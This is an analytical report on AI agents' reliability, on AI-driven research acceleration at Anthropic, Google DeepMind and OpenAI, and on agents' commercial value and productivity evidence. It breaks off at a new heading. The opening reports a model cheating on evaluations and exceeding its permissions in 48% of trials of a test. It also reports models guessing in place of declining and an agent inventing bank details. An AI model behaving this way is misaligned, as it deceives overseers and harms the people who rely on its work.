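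Some aspects of dependability don't follow from capability alone. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released that summer, than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, and the result covers only one kind of failure. But such a large change from one model to the next suggests that developers can sometimes correct a particular weakness quickly if they work on it.

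How often models guess is another sign that developers' choices matter. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline to answer. In October and November 2026, it reported how often leading models guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the spread.

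Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, so they score equally on a test that counts only correct answers. If one guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. If the other guesses on only 4%, it gives about two wrong answers and declines 38, so 97% of its answers are right.

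Answering factual questions is much simpler than doing a day's work, but guessing could do more damage in a long task. When an agent reports that it can't find a supplier's bank details, a person can look them up. If it invents them instead, the next steps may run without an error message, and the company may discover the mistake only after sending the money.

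## Whether skill at checkable tasks extends to judgement and research

The best evidence that agents are improving comes from checkable tasks, whose results a computer or an expert can verify quickly and clearly. Many important decisions in a company or laboratory are harder to verify. It may take two years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and experts may still disagree afterwards. If agents' judgement improves along with their skill at checkable tasks, they could soon run whole research projects. Otherwise, people will still have to choose what agents work on and judge the results.

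### Why the two skills might separate

Developers train models for agent work partly by reinforcement learning. In a common version, a model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the above-average attempts. For example, if a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. A developer can repeat this for thousands of problems without anyone reading the answers.

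Reinforcement learning needs a fast and accurate score, which tests and proofs supply. According to Newsroom America, which retells a report by MIT Technology Review, the method works less easily when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it soon, as with the choice of a new research direction. One computer can score half a million attempts a year with a set of tests that runs in a minute. If an idea can only be tested by a three-month experiment, a model can learn from the results only four times a year.

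Inaccurate scores slow learning too. Suppose a judge tells good work from bad correctly with probability a. Good work then passes with probability a and bad work with probability 1 − a, so the average difference in reward between them is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Perfect tests score correct attempts 1 point higher than incorrect ones. When the grader is an expert who is right 60% of the time, the average difference falls to 0.2. Training then needs roughly 25 times as many attempts to learn the same thing, because random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. Bias is a worse problem than noise because extra attempts don't remove it. If reviewers tend to prefer confident proposals, the model learns to sound confident.

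In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that these difficulties will delay progress without stopping it. He says that verifiability is a matter of degree, that standard training methods still work on hard-to-verify tasks but take longer, and that models apply some of what they learn on checkable tasks to other tasks. The calculation above supports his argument where judges make only random errors, but the argument is weaker where judges share a bias or feedback takes years.

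### How models do on tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist shortcuts and stay difficult long enough to be worth building. No program can check a proposal for those qualities, but METR's staff, who build evaluations for a living, are well placed to judge them.

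How bad this result is depends on how many designs there were and how often the same researchers would call a colleague's design useful. With 20 designs, for example, a true success rate as high as 14% could still have produced no successes by chance. The count also doesn't show whether the designs were hopeless or nearly good enough.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Todd describes a similar benchmark, LMCA, which the nonprofit Redwood Research built from more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. The researchers compare models' scores for each argument with experts' scores. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. That trend is compatible with METR's result. Todd mainly complains that people confuse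 being worse at something with not improving at it, and he thinks models are only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks.

A benchmark like LMCA measures agreement with experts, which is a limited substitute for being right. If experts share a mistake, a model that avoids it loses marks. A model could also score well by learning which arguments philosophers tend to like, without being able to tell whether a new argument is sound. The benchmark is therefore better at showing that models are catching up with experts than at showing whether models can be trusted on questions experts haven't settled.

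Todd also cites a benchmark of "research taste", the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Models design experiments to find, for example, the best way to adapt another model to a particular task. Designs score higher if they reach the same performance with less computing. Results began to improve faster around the start of 2026. This is good evidence that models are getting better at choosing experiments, but the goal is fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well they decide which goals are worth pursuing. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing that.

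Todd's evidence from other professions is mixed. On Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November, though the two scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees usually did in weeks or months. Todd also reports that about a fifth of books in 2026 are more than 25% AI-generated, and that these books earn about 10% of revenue. Readers will buy them, but sales don't measure how much of the judgement in a book came from its human author.

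Models are clearly improving at judgement tasks, but it is much less clear that they are improving as fast as they are at programming. The recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, and Todd himself acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on them, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

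### Why a low success rate is enough in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

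An employee who failed at 91% of assignments would not last long, yet this was an extraordinary result for mathematics. Failed attempts at a proof cost little and do no harm if someone can recognise them. If s is the success rate, a the cost of an attempt and v the cost of checking it, then

cost per confirmed success = (a + v) / s

The table assumes that each attempt costs $100 and that 9.3% succeed. The costs are invented to show the effect of checking.

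| How each result is checked | Cost of a check | Cost per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks a proof | $1 | about $1,100 |
| An expert reads it for a day | $1,000 | about $11,800 |
| A laboratory runs a large experiment | $100,000 | about $1.1 million |

Raising the success rate to 50% would cut every figure in the last column by about four-fifths. That would save about $900 per success in the first row and about $876,000 in the last. Good judgement about which ideas to try is therefore worth far more where checking is expensive.

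Low success rates also make the accuracy of the check more important. Of 1,000 attempts at this rate, 93 succeed and 907 fail. If reviewers wrongly accept only 5% of the failures, they let through 45 bad results, which is a third of everything they accept. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Computer checking reduces this risk, and the Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. (Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.)

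A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether its theorem was worth proving. OpenAI's model also started from a list of problems, so it didn't have to decide which questions mathematicians would care about. The release shows how far an agent can get without that judgement when it is given questions whose answers are easy to check.

### Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

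AI research involves both checkable tasks and judgement. A program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but researchers have to decide which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of expensive computing. If models were good only at checkable tasks, they should speed up some parts of AI research and leave others as slow as before.

METR based its estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate on an unusually close study of that one laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on 12 August. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly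 for data analysis.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards.

| Estimate | Current rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
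| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible explanations for the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the lower estimate would partly reflect differences in how companies prepare models for tests.

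Unreleased models also influence the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's line of very large models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that hard to maintain, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" in his title is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

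But a jump may still be part of the explanation. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data well. A one-off jump would make the continuing rate of growth lower than the past year's rise suggests. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 29 in the past year. If 5 of those 29 points came from a one-off move to larger models, the continuing rate is 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are versions of models already on the chart, which would mean there are fewer independent data points than there seem to be.

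None of these estimates shows by itself that AI caused the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. They think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be raising it by two-thirds. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same share would mean AI raises it from 1.06 to 1.3, or about 23%.

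Figures for code point in the same direction. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that, if a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. Others at METR disagree. One simple economic model shows how sensitive such conclusions are. If code has a weight w in a researcher's output and everything else has a weight of 1 − w, then eight times as much code raises output by a factor of

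8^w

Output doubles if the weight w is one third and rises by 68% if it is one quarter. If agents write twice as many lines of code to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and output rises by 59% with a weight of one third. Even if each researcher's output doubled, the pace of research might not double, because experiments also need computing power.

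### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose when they depended on the removed material.

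*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report cautiously said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the speedup at just below two and said this central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

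Naam calls withholding the most compelling evidence irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer cuts but accepts them in exchange for the access, and he reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR's own description gives less reason for confidence. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

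METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic were running short of people with the judgement to choose good experiments, METR would probably have noticed signs of it in eleven weeks. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR looked for such a shortage or how it would have recognised one.

Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, and METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models are getting better at checkable work more quickly, but it doesn't show the same for judgement, or that agents supply any of the judgement in Anthropic's research. A team in which people choose the experiments and agents write the code could produce the same results.

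### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

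Less than two months later, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He may have been describing newer work, or using the term loosely for any help that AI gives its developers. The October report is better evidence because it rests on a measured trend, but it could be out of date.

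On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks under human direction. This definition leaves out most of the judgement in research, because a person has to define the task. OpenAI says its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

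A system can meet this definition and still fail often. In October, agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of their delegated two- to four-hour tasks without help. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

### How all three accounts could be true

The companies may simply divide their research work differently. If agents speed up a share c of the work by a factor of s and leave the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

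1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

Suppose agents speed up well-defined tasks fourfold. Research would then go 1.8 times as fast at a company where such tasks make up 60% of the work, but only 1.3 times as fast at one where they make up 30%. The same agents could therefore produce a speed-up close to METR's estimate at one company and a much smaller one at another. However fast the agents became, research at the first company could never go more than 2.5 times as fast unless they also took over some of the remaining 40% of the work, which might be mostly judgement.

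A small speed-up is also hard to detect. On an index that rises by 15 points a year, progress 1.3 times as fast adds only about one extra point in three months. That is smaller than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what dprkay takes to be versions of the same model on METR's chart of Anthropic's models. Google DeepMind could have had a modest speed-up without its trend changing visibly. It could also have needed the extra help just to keep progress steady, if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

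Scoring all three companies' internal models on the same index, over the same months, would show whether their rates of progress really differ. Each company already has its own index, including OpenAI, which lists one among its measures of research output. If Anthropic's scores had risen twice as fast as before while Google's had kept their earlier pace, the difference would be real. If both companies' scores had sped up by a similar amount, the disagreement would come mostly from their different measures. The comparison wouldn't show whether agents caused any speed-up, because a company that buys more computers also improves faster. To test that, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents, give every team the same computing budget, and compare the results.

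Testing judgement requires a different experiment. Agents and researchers each propose ideas, and a laboratory tries a random selection without knowing who proposed which, then compares how often each group's ideas work. If 20% of the researchers' ideas work and 10% of the agents' do, the laboratory would need to try about 200 from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible when each experiment takes an afternoon, but 400 trials of research directions that each take a year would need more staff and computing than any laboratory could spare.

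## How much commercial value depends on autonomy

An agent that often fails and has poor judgement can still save a company money if someone can catch its failures cheaply. How much autonomy matters to its commercial value therefore depends mostly on how much it costs to check the agent's work, compared with doing the work by hand and with missing a mistake.

### When an unreliable agent is worth using

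The prices in this illustration are invented. A person does a task for $200. An agent attempts it for $5, a reviewer spends $40 worth of time checking the result, and the person redoes every task that fails the review. If p is the agent's chance of success, the expected cost per task is

5 + 40 + (1 − p) × 200

At a 60% success rate, the average cost per task is $125, so the company saves $75 a task. The agent saves money whenever its success rate p is above 22.5%, the point at which p × $200 equals the $45 spent on the run and the review.

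If nobody reviews the work, each failure costs whatever damage it does, L, and the expected cost is

5 + (1 − p) × L

At a 60% success rate, an agent working without review is cheaper than a person only if an undetected error costs less than about $490, and cheaper than the same agent with review only if an error costs less than $300.

| Success rate | Cost per task with review | Unreviewed agent is cheaper than a person if an error costs less than | Unreviewed agent is cheaper than a reviewed one if an error costs less than |
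|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $125 | $488 | $300 |
| 90% | $65 | $1,950 | $600 |
| 99% | $47 | $19,500 | $4,200 |
| 99.9% | $45.20 | $195,000 | $40,200 |

A company that reviews all of an agent's work gains $60 a task when the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but only $1.80 when it rises from 99% to 99.9%. The second improvement matters a great deal to a company that wants to stop reviewing, because it cuts undetected errors by 90%.

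At these prices, a perfect agent would save $195 a task without review and $155 with it, so about four-fifths of the possible saving doesn't require autonomy. That share is smaller when review is expensive. If a lawyer has to reread all the source documents to check a contract, and the review costs $120 instead of $40, an agent whose work is reviewed has to succeed more than 62.5% of the time to save any money. Even a perfect agent would then save only $75 with review, so more than 60% of the possible saving would depend on using its work without review.

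Reliability therefore matters least where a result is quick to check, such as a code change with good tests, or where an expert would read it closely anyway, such as a list of papers for a researcher. It matters most in work that leaves no time for review, such as answering the phone, and in very small tasks. For example, if an employee can write a reply to a customer for $4 and check one for $2.50, checking uses up most of the saving. Payments and deletions also need reliability, because L may be thousands of times the price of the task.

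Reviewers also miss some failures. If this reviewer misses a fifth of them and each missed failure costs $1,000, the expected cost at 60% success rises from $125 to $189, which is hardly better than doing without the agent. But the calculation assumes the person's own work is flawless, which makes the agent look worse than it should.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Companies already spend heavily on agents that need supervision. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to the company's stock market filing (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

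Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a slightly lower third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion and calculates growth of 45% over three months. Combined with the half-year total, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of almost 150%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. The Straits Times also mentions cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Both explanations concern Anthropic's share of the market, so the slowdown is poor evidence that demand for agents is weakening.

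OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales projected over a whole year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that this figure had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

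The share of this money that pays for agents is harder to establish. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about an eighth of Anthropic's average annualised revenue in the first quarter. Coding's share is probably much higher, because other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their own programming tools. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says that it and enterprise customers together bring in more than half of revenue. The two categories overlap, since businesses also buy Claude Code. OpenAI's total includes ChatGPT subscriptions, and many subscribers never delegate a task to an agent.

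### How the two companies count sales through partners

The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable because they count sales through cloud providers differently. Many customers buy models through a provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the payment. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the provider's part as a sales and marketing expense. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a company that counts only what it receives would report $80 of revenue and the same profit.

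In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Sources later told Axios that this figure had been adjusted upwards to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026). The change in method added $20 billion, or 40%, to OpenAI's figure.

The narrower method would probably change Anthropic's revenue less. Nolan reports that nearly half of that revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud providers keep 20% of those sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on the narrower method would be about $15.3 billion instead of $17 billion. If they keep 30%, it would be about $14.5 billion. They would have to keep more than four-fifths for Anthropic's figure to fall to OpenAI's $10 billion. The choice of method also can't explain the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's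 revenue in a year. Even if the providers kept everything from marketplace sales, more than $8.5 billion would remain, about six times Anthropic's full total for the same quarter of 2025. The dispute matters to investors comparing the two companies but has little bearing on whether agents sell.

### What revenue can't show about value to the buyer

In the illustration above, the developer earns $5 from a task on which the buyer saves $75. If the reviewer is careless and the errors are expensive, the developer still earns $5 but the buyer loses money. Developer revenue is therefore not a reliable measure of how much customers gain, or whether they gain at all.

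Customers who pay for usage also pay for failed runs. An agent that charges $5 a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs an average of $8.33 per success, if someone can identify the failures and rerun them. At the same price per run, an agent that never failed would cost $5 per success. Better reliability could therefore reduce a developer's revenue from the same amount of work, although it would probably also attract more work.

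Selling agents below cost can make them look more valuable than they are. Customers may pay $5 for something they wouldn't buy at $15, while investors cover the difference. This is a bigger concern for OpenAI, which spent about $2 for every $1 it took in, than for Anthropic, whose operating loss of $567 million was about 3% of its third-quarter revenue. But much of OpenAI's spending goes to developing future models and serving free users, so the overall figure doesn't show that it sells its agents below cost.

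Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than total sales. A company that tries an agent for three months may be curious or afraid of missing out, but one that renews and expands its contract after a year has had time to notice whether the agent helps. Before the filing, Morningstar's analyst wanted to know whether customers were renewing and expanding their contracts, and how much usage they had committed to by contract. Even renewals don't measure autonomy, because customers pay the same price whether they check every line of an agent's code or none of it.

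### What randomised trials have found about productivity

The most direct way to measure an agent's value is to compare people working with and without it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI was making them faster.

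The result is now dated because it concerns tools from early 2025, before most developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code projects. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
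| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR still believes, partly from talking with developers, that AI was speeding them up by early 2026. It also believes the trial probably understated the gain.

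METR's trial had become difficult to run because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% were holding back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city when they were used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

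Withholding tasks in this way hides part of the benefit. Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the other 60. AI then reduces the total time by 20%. If developers withhold 20 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured reduction is only 12.5%, and if they withhold all 40, it is zero.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), at least partly supports this account. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld were probably ones where it helped more. But 12% is still a modest gain for tasks on which they had expected large savings.

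Measuring time had also become harder. A developer might give a task to an agent, spend 50 minutes on something else and return for ten minutes to check the result. The estimated speedup depends heavily on whether that counts as ten minutes or an hour. Some developers also never finished tasks on which METR had barred them from using AI, and some produced work of different quality with AI than without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the data as suggesting "material acceleration". That is a fair guess about the direction, but the full update calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

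METR has since tried a design that avoids most of these problems. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants therefore could not withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI.

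Participants with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task was also the kind agents do best, because a computer can measure the result. But the result is useful evidence that a better model can create value that doesn't depend on autonomy, by making a person much more productive while they stay involved.

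### What surveys and code records add

People report much larger gains than the trials have found. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

The gap between speed and value makes sense because the extra tasks may be worth less. A developer who used to finish one $900 task a day might now finish three, but the two extra ones could be minor improvements worth $300 each that nobody would have bothered with before. Speed would triple, but value would rise by only two-thirds.

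There are good reasons to doubt answers this large. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI was raising the value of their work by 30% in March 2025. Around that time, METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The two results can both be true because the people and tasks were different, but the developers in the trial had misjudged how AI affected their own work. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

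Records of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Epoch AI examined contributors' changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. By these estimates, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, or at least three ordinary working days, on a small but growing fraction of the days they contributed. No one timed engineers doing the work without AI, and even experts' estimates of a task's length are often wrong by a factor of three or four. The contributors also work on a coding agent, so they probably use it better than most people.

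In the GitHub study cited by Witkin, product releases rose by only 30%, while programming activity rose much more. METR's survey also suggests a difference between activity and value. Neither study randomly assigned agents, so the people who used them most may have been more productive to begin with. For a company deciding what to pay for agents, the rise in releases is more relevant than the rise in activity, because customers don't pay for code that is never released.

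### What agents cost compared with staff

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI had daily agent usage worth $2,400 at the prices outside customers pay, according to The Rundown AI's report on the company's November study. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That works out to about $53 per hour of agent time, though this estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average.

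The daily total is easier to compare with a salary, because an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of human work. At $2,400 a day, the agents cost about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. If a person's output is worth what the person costs, the agents must raise that output by the following amounts to pay for themselves.

| Daily cost of the person | Extra output needed to cover $2,400 of agents |
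|---|---|
| $800 | 300% |
| $2,000 | 120% |
| $4,000 | 60% |

Spending this much could make sense for a very highly paid researcher but be wasteful for an ordinary programmer. OpenAI's costs are lower than its list prices if it sells access at a profit, and its researchers don't pay the bill themselves. Heavy use inside the company therefore shows that its researchers find agents helpful, but it doesn't show that an outside customer would pay as much.

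Another estimate of the value comes from the survey in which OpenAI's median respondent would give up 40% of the team for three months of access to the best agents. If a team of ten loses four people, the other six must each produce 67% more to compensate. By this reckoning, the median respondent expected agents to raise each person's output by at least that much, compared with working without them. A 67% gain would cover $2,400 a day for someone who costs at least about $3,600 a day. The question was hypothetical, and people tend to overestimate what AI adds to their work, so the true gain may well be lower.

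Costs are also rising fast. OpenAI reported a median of just over $600 a day for August, four times the figure two months earlier, and more than $7,000 for the heaviest tenth of users. Emberson finds a similar growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That growth can't last, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day. At some point the company will have to ask whether the next agent is worth its price. In the illustration at the start, raising the cost of a run from $5 to $50 doubles the success rate the agent needs to break even, from 22.5% to 45%.

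### Failed and cancelled projects

The evidence on failed projects is much weaker than the evidence on revenue. Companies rarely publicise the agents they abandon, and consultancies that count failures often sell advice on how to avoid them. In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Gartner made this prediction when agents were far weaker, and it does not show how many projects have failed since.

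VentureBeat's August 2026 survey did ask about past events. Among respondents whose organisations test agents, 61% reported an agent that passed testing and then failed in front of customers. The share of respondents reporting at least one such failure can be much higher than the share of agents that fail. For example, if each agent has an independent 10% chance of such a failure in a year, a company with nine agents has about a 61% chance of seeing at least one.

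A high cancellation rate can also be a sign of sensible experimenting. A company that spends $100,000 on each of ten trials, cancels nine and keeps one that saves $2 million a year has done well, although 90% of its projects failed. A company that keeps all ten running because nobody has measured what they save may be losing money, and would report no cancellations. It would be more useful to know why companies cancel projects. More reliable agents would help if the reason is that reviewing their work takes too long, but not if it's poor data or a task nobody needed.

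### Why employment is a weak test of autonomy

If agents could replace whole workers, the effect should eventually appear in employment data. The findings so far are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI*, October 2026). Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

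Call centres should be among the first workplaces where AI affects employment, because chatbots can handle some enquiries from start to finish. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026). The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association reports that its contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). Work may be moving between countries as well as from people to AI.

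Even a clear fall in employment wouldn't show that agents can work alone. In the opening example, the agent fails 40% of the time and a person reviews everything, yet the cost of human labour per task falls from $200 to $120. The company therefore needs 40% fewer staff for the same amount of work. If lower costs lead customers to order two-thirds more work, it needs as many people as before. That would be true even if a more reliable agent had produced the same saving. Managers can also stop hiring juniors because they expect agents to improve, long before the agents can do the job.

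## What experts predict and how their forecasts have done

Published forecasts of when AI will be able to do white-collar work differ by decades. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at desk work by 2050, assuming this happens this century. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

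### How researchers collect expert judgement

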